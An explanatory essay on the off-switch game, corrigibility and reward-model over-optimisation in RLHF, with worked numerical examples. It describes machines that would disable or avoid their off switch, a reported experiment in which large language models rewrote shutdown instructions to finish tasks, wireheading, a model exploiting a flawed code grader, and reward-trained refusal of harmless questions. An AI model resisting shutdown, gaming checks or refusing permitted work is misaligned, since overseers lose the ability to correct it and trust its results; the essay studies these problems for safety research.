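A person who sees a machine going wrong will usually want to stop it. But a machine can rarely achieve its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep people from using its off switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a machine can have a reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure what the person wants. The paper's model is a small assistance game, in which the machine's payoff is the person's utility.

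### The off-switch game

Suppose a household robot could paint its owner's kitchen green. A green kitchen has utility U for her, and leaving the kitchen as it is has utility 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U could have. The robot has three options. It can paint without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait, and she then either lets it paint or switches it off.

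If she never makes mistakes, she will let it paint whenever U is above 0. Waiting therefore gives her the larger of U and 0, and we can compare

waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

the better of painting and switching off: max(E[U], 0)

The theorem is that waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative. This is because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If U might be negative, max(U, 0) is sometimes larger than U, so its average is larger than E[U]. If U might be positive, the average of max(U, 0) is larger than 0.

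Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to U being 10 and 40% to U being −10. Painting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she will stop the robot if U is −10. The gain of 4 over painting is the value of information, since the robot learns from her decision whether U is positive.

The robot gains from waiting only if it treats her decision as evidence about U. If it believed the switch would stop it at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and it would paint straight away. Replacing its beliefs about U with their average, 2, would also remove the incentive to wait. A robot that is certain U is 2 gains nothing by waiting, and expects to lose something if she might stop it by mistake.

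### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, either stopping a job she would like or allowing one she would hate. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95% sure that she would like a green kitchen, painting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e. It should then wait only if e is below 0.05.

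| Chance that she would like it | Paint without asking | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time | Wait, if she errs 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5 |

The two thresholds, 0.4 and 0.05, are also the chances that the robot's best guess is wrong. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the robot should defer to her only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. It has more reason to wait when a mistaken action would do more harm. Suppose a green kitchen she hates has a utility of −100. A robot that is 95% sure she would like green then gets 4.5 on average from painting and 9.5 − 14.5e from waiting, so it should wait if e is below about 0.34.

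This example resembles the version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which uses Harsanyi's method of letting a lottery pick the unknown utility and makes the action good with probability p and bad otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noisy-choice model instead, so that the person mostly errs when U is close to 0. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

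σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly her chance of letting the robot go ahead rises with U. A correction is a decision she makes against the robot's best guess. If she never errs and μ is 2, the incentive is about 3.07 when σ is 10, but less than 0.01 when σ is 1.

Sometimes the machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Making a machine as unsure as possible can also make it defer too often. Suppose the evidence supports 95% confidence, but the designer makes the robot act as if it were 60% sure. If its owner errs 20% of the time, the robot will wait, which has an expected value of 7.5, even though painting has an expected value of 9. In the researchers' simulations, machines were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence,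 and extra uncertainty reduced their usefulness more when they had more actions to choose from.

The theorem also assumes that there is only one decision, that the robot's probabilities are correct, and that interrupting the owner doesn't lower her payoff. If an interruption lowers it by 1, a robot that is 95% sure shouldn't ask her even if she never errs, because her expected payoff is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 if the robot asks and 9 if it acts without asking.

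### Deference shrinks as the machine learns

Another assumption is that the robot can learn about U only from the owner's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If the robot could learn the owner's taste for certain from her photographs, doing so would be worth 6, compared with only 5 for waiting for her decision when she errs 10% of the time.

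Learning from the owner herself can have the same effect. Suppose the robot may paint several rooms, and she would like green in all of them or in none. It asks about the kitchen and she agrees. If she errs 10% of the time, the probability that she likes green rises from 60% to

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

Painting the next room without asking is now worth 8.6 and asking is worth 8.3, so the machine should go ahead. If it asked and she said no, the probability would only fall back to 60% and painting would still be the better choice, so it has no reason to wait for her answer.

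An article on the AI safety website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from a person, any remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to her, because the averaging result implies that it should act on its average utility function.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that some disobedience can be good for the owner. They studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. They proved that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, it does better by disobeying some of them. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It eventually gained most from disobeying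 careless people, although it took longer to learn from their orders.

If a robot's model of its owner is correct, the owner has little to fear from losing control of the robot. But people want an off switch mainly in case something in the machine is wrong, perhaps including its model of them.

### Wrong rewards, priors and models of the person

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in the reward function. In one of its games, a machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. In 10% of games, a sign error makes the machine treat the −50 as +54. The faulty machine is still unsure whether the risky option is worth 2 or 54, but both are more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the person tells it. The risky option is really worth −50 in half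 of these games, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The other 95% of games can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. If its designer hard-codes it to obey, the person can order the safe option and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty machine that can avoid the place where the switch works will do so. Carey also considered giving the machine as much reward for shutting down as it expected from carrying on. This worked if avoiding the switch gave the machine slightly less reward than leaving it alone, but failed if avoiding it gave slightly more.

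A wrong prior can do similar damage. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its owner likes green, but she hates it. If it thinks she errs 5% of the time, it will still be 84% sure after she tells it to stop. If it starts out 100% sure, it will remain so no matter how many times she tells it to stop.

The robot may also be wrong about how often she errs. Suppose it is 60% sure that she likes green and thinks she errs 45% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. It will value waiting at 1.5 and painting straight away at 2, so it will paint, although waiting is really worth 5.8.

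Milli and colleagues found that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something the person cares about. It may even do worse than a robot that follows every order. Suppose a robot is painting a room and the fumes make its owner ill, but its candidate reward functions include only colour and cost. If she orders it to stop a cheap job in her favourite colour, none of the candidates accounts for the order, and the robot will treat it as a mistake.

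### Keeping the machine open to correction

A designer can reduce this risk by including many possible concerns, even some that probably don't matter. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that followed every order. Carey replies that no machine can reason about every possible world and every possible reward function, so designers will have to use approximations, which may leave out something important or contain bugs.

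Milli and colleagues also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether its model could account for them, and kept obeying if it couldn't. This robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't. But Carey points out that a machine that can't tell shutting down from some other action could pass the check and still ignore every shutdown instruction.

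Another option is to have the machine treat a correction as strong evidence. If the painting robot assumes its owner errs 10% of the time, it will keep asking her until it is 90% sure. Lowering that rate to 1% makes it keep asking until it is 99% sure. This only delays the point at which the robot stops asking, and it makes the robot follow more of her mistakes.

Reading her actions as deliberate signals can make them much stronger evidence. In the block-building game, a robot that gives the wide shape a probability of b and interprets the person's actions literally can't raise that probability above

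2b / (1 + b)

after seeing her put a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that if b is below 1/3, this limit is below 1/2, so she can't correct the robot in one step however rational it assumes she is. A robot that reads the block as a signal avoids this limit, but only if her goal is one that it considers possible.

### When the person knows less than the machine

So far the owner has known everything the robot knows about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player have private information. In their example, a machine has some code for deleting its owner's files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, while the machine knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

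| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the machine always asks, an owner with version 1.0 expects −1 from running the code and refuses, while an owner with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average is higher if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, an owner with version 1.0 should still refuse and one with version 2.0 should still agree, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore runs the code without asking the owner half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and the machine has the same payoffs as she does.

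If the machine can tell her which code it has, she can make the right decision every time, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that there is a best plan in which the machine always defers if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if she already knows it all. But partial improvements in what she knows can make the machine defer less often. In a version with three operating systems, the machine should always ask when the owner can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it should run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the machine a few more messages to send can also make it ask less often.

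These plans require the owner to draw conclusions from the fact that the machine asks. If it asks only about modern code, for instance, she must infer that the code is modern. If she doesn't make such inferences, giving her more information can make both players worse off, so the machine may have a reason to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, a payoff that both players share, questions that don't reduce that payoff, and an owner who never makes mistakes. They accept that the payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, so a machine that bypasses her to maximize it may do something she would have wanted to stop.

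### Making deference a priority

Designers could instead make deference part of what the machine values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a machine five scores, one each for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The machine maximizes a weighted sum of them, with weights chosen so that doing its task better can't make up for failing to wait, lying or doing something irreversible.

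Suppose the total includes only the scores for the task and for waiting. The task score is between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1. The waiting score is 1 if the robot waits and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off, and has a weight of 11. Waiting then adds 22 more to the total than not waiting, and can lower the task score by at most 20. So the robot will wait even if it is certain that its owner wants a green kitchen and that she will stop it by mistake. It will also wait if she knows less than it does, so the problems that Garber and colleagues found don't arise.

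The proof for a single decision assumes that the task score has a known limit and that the machine calculates and maximizes the total exactly. Nayebi also proves an upper limit on the probability of failure over many steps if the machine learns the five scores with small errors and any new machines it creates inherit the same scores.

Deference doesn't guarantee a good result, because a machine can wait for approval and then do harm that its owner has allowed. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the machine does no harm on average if its owner always stops it when she expects harm, and if switching it off isn't harmful on average. The equivalent result for many steps requires the expected task score, even in the worst safe situation, to be at least the highest possible score for one step, which is a very demanding condition.

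A robot that always defers to its owner will also follow her mistakes. If the robot is 95% sure its action is right and she errs 20% of the time, waiting for her decision lowers her average payoff by 1.5. A self-driving car that always deferred would have to wait for a decision even from a toddler.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proposes a safety layer that stops a utility-maximizing machine from resisting changes to its goals. Proofs and simulations support the design in non-hostile environments, but a strong enough attacker could break the layer.

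### Incomplete preferences and absolute priorities

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that machines need uncertainty about preferences, but that uncertainty isn't enough. In their version of the off-switch game, the machine first learns from a set of the person's choices. They prove that if she sometimes errs, the machine will remain under her control only if it models its uncertainty about her utility function rather than relying on a single best prediction.

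Benavoli and his colleagues' second argument is about incomplete preferences. Suppose the owner has no ranking of green and blue, but the robot repeatedly makes her choose between them. She may pick each colour half the time. A robot that assumes everyone has a complete ranking will take these reversals for errors and may conclude that she is wrong nearly half the time. It would then stop asking for her approval, even for jobs where she has a clear preference. They would let her say that she can't choose, and have the robot learn a set of utility functions.

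Their third argument concerns instructions to shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had shown that a machine will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the button unpressed, and to make them press it if it prefers the button pressed. He also argued that any machine capable enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Benavoli and colleagues show how the problem arises if the value of obeying the shutdown instruction is added to the value of the task. For example, if obeying is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 150, the machine will finish the task instead of shutting down.

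One proposal is for the machine to compare its options by obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. No task is then valuable enough to justify disobeying. Whether the machine prefers to shut down must also depend on the person's instructions, so that it has no reason to seek shutdown when nobody has asked for it.

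Lexicographic preferences violate the continuity axiom, under which some tiny risk of disobedience would be acceptable in return for a better result. (The title calls them "non-Archimedean" because one value is infinitely larger than another.) Taken literally, they could lead a robot to spend all day reducing its chance of missing an instruction from one in a billion to one in two billion instead of painting. Giving obedience infinite priority may also be unnecessary. If the value of the task has a known limit, a large finite weight on obedience is enough to rule out deliberate disobedience, as in Nayebi's design.

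### Evidence from real systems

All these results are supported by proofs, worked examples and simulations, not by tests on deployed systems. Benavoli and his colleagues also describe an experiment by Schlatter and others on large language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three tasks to complete and was warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others sometimes rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction to finish the tasks.

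The experiment shows that released models can resist shutdown. This is more relevant to the idea of giving shutdown priority than to the off-switch theorem. The researchers put an instruction to allow shutdown either in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, or in the user's message. Most models were more likely to resist when it was in the system prompt, so a designer who wants obedience to come first can't rely on putting the instruction there. The experiment doesn't test the off-switch theorem, because the theorem is about a machine that maximizes a person's utility while unsure what that utility is, and nobody has shown that these models do so.

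## Stated and learned rewards as evidence of what people want

Most machines don't have to work out a person's goals from scratch, because a designer gives them a reward function or trains them on people's ratings. Designers usually treat this stated or learned reward as the objective itself, but they can also treat it as evidence of what people want, just as a colleague's choice of fruit is evidence of what the colleague likes.

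### Reading a reward function in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target and penalises grass. The robot then meets lava, which her function doesn't penalise, so a robot that maximises the function may drive straight into it.

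The function was fine for the places Alice had in mind. The researchers therefore assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true reward function. Let w be the true weights on features such as grass and lava, and w̃ the weights she wrote down. A robot that follows w̃ in the training environment will collect certain feature totals on average, which we can call φ̃. Then

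P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. This is the noisy-choice formula with reward functions as the options. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she could have written.

Suppose a robot can go around a lawn in six steps or take a four-step route that crosses three squares of grass, and each step lowers the reward by 1. Alice can write a reward function that sends it around or one that sends it across. If she minds grass, and each square lowers the reward by another 1, going around is worth −6 and going across −7. With β = 1, there is a 73% chance that she writes the grass-avoiding function. If she doesn't mind grass, going across is worth −4, and the chance is only 12%. A robot that starts with even odds on whether she minds grass, and is then given the grass-avoiding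 function, should be 86% sure that she does.

The training environment contained no lava, so the robot would have touched none whatever reward function Alice had written. Her choice of function therefore doesn't change the robot's probabilities for the weight on lava, whereas a robot that took her function literally would be certain that lava is harmless.

Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every function she might have written. One of the researchers' shortcuts is to find the behaviour that her function produces in training, pretend she demonstrated it β times, and apply Ziebart's maximum-entropy method. They considered only reward functions that are weighted sums of features, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of true reward functions for which Bayesian inference is feasible.

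### Cautious planning

Uncertainty about lava is not enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose a square of lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and driving through it saves two steps, worth 1 each. The lava's average value is 0, so by the averaging result the robot should take the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and made the robot plan for the worst case among reward functions sampled from its updated probabilities. In the worst case, the short cut is 8 worse than the long way round, so the robot takes the long way.

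A more realistic prior would have the same effect here. If the robot thought there was a 70% chance that unfamiliar terrain was harmful, the lava would have an average value of −4 and the short cut wouldn't be worth taking. Worst-case planning doesn't need such a prior, but the researchers admit that it would also make the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. They suggest that robots should ask their designers about such things.

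Like any maximin rule, this one needs a common zero for the candidate reward functions. In the researchers' tests, the rule worked best when the robot's average behaviour in training was given a value of zero under every candidate. Picking the worst candidate separately for each step also helped, because a small sample may contain one function that penalises lava and another that penalises some other hazard, but none that penalises both.

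In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps, these robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no feature for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as the target, which led the literal robots astray. The cautious robots reasoned from training behaviour that depended on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to infer the weights on the raw measurements and how uncertain those weights were. The simulated designers' mistakes were simpler than real ones, since a real designer may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

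### A reward signal is not the reward

In reinforcement learning, if a person supplies a machine's numerical rewards, the machine can increase its total reward by taking over the controls or manipulating her. AI researchers call this wireheading. Russell attributes it to a mistake in the mathematical framework. In his view, the number a person chooses to send as a "reward signal" is evidence, possibly noisy, of her preferences.

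Suppose a machine has bought its colleague a banana, and bananas are equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3 to her. After lunch she will press a green button if she loved it and a red one if she didn't. If the machine's objective is green presses, it should rewire the red button to register as green. But suppose its objective is for her to have good lunches, and it treats a press only as evidence of what she likes. With the buttons intact, it can buy another banana tomorrow if she presses green and an apple, worth 0.65, if she presses red, so tomorrow's lunch is worth 0.775 on average. If it rewires the red button, it will see green either way and learn nothing, so it will buy the apple, because a banana is worth only 0.6 on average. Rewiring therefore lowers the expected value of her lunch by 0.125 because, as Russell puts it in his slides, "hijacking the mechanism loses information".

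The machine might instead try to change the colleague's tastes so that she is easier to please. Russell proposes defining the machine's objective as her original reward function, so that changing her tastes doesn't help the machine achieve it.

This argument has the same weakness as the off-switch theorem. Once the machine is sure of her tastes, it learns nothing more from the buttons and loses nothing by breaking them. The argument also works only if the machine understands that its rewiring caused the green light. It doesn't apply to a machine whose training simply rewards high numbers, which is how developers train most language models.

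### From comparisons to a single score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a score. The fit uses the noisy-choice formula, so if one answer scores 1 point more than another, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

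average score − c × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this step, and c is the weight on that penalty.

The second step discards uncertainty about preferences. Many reward functions would fit the comparisons about equally well, but the developers keep only one. An answer that resembles thousands of the compared answers and an answer unlike any of them can both score 3, and the reinforcement learning step treats the two scores as equally reliable.

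The averaging result might seem to justify this, since the language model gets no further evidence about preferences during the third step. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a version of the result for this setting. Suppose each answer's score is its average true reward given all the comparisons, calculated from correct probabilities. Then any policy that relies only on those comparisons has an expected true reward equal to its expected score, however hard the developers optimise.

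But a reward model fitted in the usual way gives a best fit rather than these averages, and its errors are larger for some answers than for others. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each answer's score equals its true quality plus a normally distributed error with a mean of 0. The error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99 answers in 100, and 3 for the remaining one, which is of an odd kind that raters never saw. A developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

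| Answers to choose from | True quality, choosing by score | True quality, choosing by correct average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

With 10,000 answers, the highest-scoring answer is nearly always an odd one with a large positive error. It scores about 8, but its true quality averages only 0.8. True quality averages half the score for an ordinary answer and a tenth of the score for an odd one. A developer who chose answers by these averages would almost always pick an ordinary answer and would gain from a longer search.

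### Early measurements of over-optimisation

The rise and fall in the middle column is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

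They found that the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score was close to

d(a − bd) when choosing the best of n answers

d(a − b log d) with reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. If a is 2 and b is 0.5 in the first formula, for example, the gold score peaks at 2 when the developer picks the best of about 150 answers, and falls to 1.5 at about 22,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance.

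Gao and colleagues point out that errors of the same size everywhere would make the gold score lower than expected but wouldn't make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. In their tests, the penalty on divergence didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it was equivalent to stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

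*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so avoiding a separate reward model doesn't solve the problem.

### How far the evidence can stretch

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly like

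√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on divergence. A developer should therefore raise the limit only in proportion to the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the predicted dependence on M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. But a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, so the evidence for the exact shape is weaker than the evidence that returns diminish quickly.

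A small divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, its answers were longer, contained more citations and legal jargon, and were correct much less often.

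Testing the reward model on ordinary answers may not reveal the problem in advance. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how well a reward model would train a language model. Partly trained reward models sometimes gave better results than fully trained ones.

### Keeping the uncertainty

One remedy is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. A developer can use the average of their scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from the formula

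adjusted score = −c ln E[exp(−r/c)]

where the average is over the possible rewards r. A very large c gives the ordinary average, and a c close to zero gives the lowest score. If r follows a normal distribution, the adjusted score is its mean minus its variance divided by 2c.

Suppose eight reward models give an answer 2 points and two give it −2. Its average score is 1.2, higher than that of a plainer answer that all ten models score at 1. With c = 1, the first answer's adjusted score is −0.46, so the plainer answer wins.

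The averaging result gives no reason to penalise uncertainty when the average is correct. The best argument for a penalty is that the average usually isn't correct. In the example with odd answers, a high score with a large error should be reduced a lot, and a penalty on disagreement can roughly imitate that reduction. How well it works depends on whether disagreement tracks the size of the error. Hahami and colleagues note that estimating the variance from only five models gives a typical error of about 71%. Models trained on the same comparisons may also share the same mistake. If they have all learned to reward apologies, as a reward model did in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), they won't disagree about an answer full of apologies.

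A Bayesian reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores without an ensemble. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that using a network to predict this distribution and penalizing uncertainty kept training stable for longer than existing methods did. A penalty weight of 10 worked best. In two examples, a language model trained with an ordinary reward model had started refusing harmless questions, while the one trained with the penalty still answered them.

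Other studies are less encouraging. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several uncertainty-aware reward models and found that the best one varied from case to case, but it didn't test them in reinforcement learning. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) applies a disagreement penalty to a system that ranks lists of items, but its comparison with a single reward model can't show how much of the difference comes from the penalty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model close to its starting point in a first stage of training, as a precaution, made it exploit the reward model more in a later stage.

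*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested PAR, a method that transforms the reward model's scores before training uses them. PAR produced some of the clearest recent gains, although it doesn't estimate uncertainty. The win rate of Gemma2-9B's answers fell to zero after about 2,600 steps with the untransformed scores, but training remained stable with PAR. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed without PAR and kept a win rate above 60% with it, while Qwen3-4B-Base showed no collapse either way. A developer can therefore prevent some failures without knowing which scores are unreliable, but preventing them doesn't tell her which answers people would want.

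### When raters disagree

The uncertainty discussed so far comes from having too few comparisons. Uncertainty can also come from raters wanting different things, which more data won't change. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as which rater made it.

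Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find this information slightly annoying, at a cost of 1 each, while the other 20% gain 20 each. If the two groups' utilities are on a common scale, mentioning the grant is worth

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2

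on average. But only 20% of comparisons favour it, so the reward model will score it about 1.4 points below an answer that leaves it out. An ensemble trained on a million such comparisons would agree on this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the usual fit ranks answers by the average probability that a rater prefers them to another answer, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but not in general. No method can always recover average utility from these comparisons, because they show which answer each rater prefers but not by how much. Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

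The researchers' alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of utilities. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, raters should prefer the better answer 84% of the time when the two variances add up to 1, but only 63% of the time when they add up to 9. An answer that wins less consistently than its mean suggests therefore gets a large variance.

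They tested the method on comparisons published by Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of them and the less harmful answer in the other half, but the reward model wasn't given the criterion used for each comparison. The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The results below are for a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values.

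| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both, judged by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom of its distribution, which penalises answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. The researchers tested only the reward models, so the table doesn't show how often a chatbot trained with them would give harmful answers.

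### Automatic checks

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. Raters' fatigue and disagreements don't affect the program's results. But the program is a fixed objective, like Alice's reward function, and its author may have overlooked something.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model learned to write code with a grader that had a known flaw. The grader accepted any run_tests() function the model wrote, even one that tested nothing, as long as it ran without an error. Once the model discovered this during training, it exploited the flaw reliably, and the rate of cheating reached 49.8% with a prompt like the one used in training. The flaw was part of the experiment, so this figure doesn't show how common such behaviour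 is elsewhere. A stronger penalty on divergence reduced the cheating, but the model's accuracy ended within three percentage points of where it started. A more targeted penalty reduced the cheating and kept the gains in accuracy.

Developers can also improve the check. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, stops the model's code from reading the expected outputs and changes some public tests so that memorised answers fail. Its designers also attack their own checks to find weaknesses. But training can't correct a flaw that the reward doesn't reveal. In an example from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to produce a sequence of 12 digits, but the check covers only the last two. A wrong answer with the right ending earns the same reward as a correct one, so telling them apart takes a separate audit.

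A passed test is still evidence, but its strength depends on how the model passed. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and always pass, and 5% of the incorrect ones pass by luck. A program that passes is then 95% likely to be correct. If training teaches the model a trick that makes every incorrect program pass, the pass rate rises from 52.5% to 100%, but a program that passes is now only 50% likely to be correct. The higher pass rate is a great improvement only if passing is the goal, so a developer who treats passing as evidence will want to read some of the programs.
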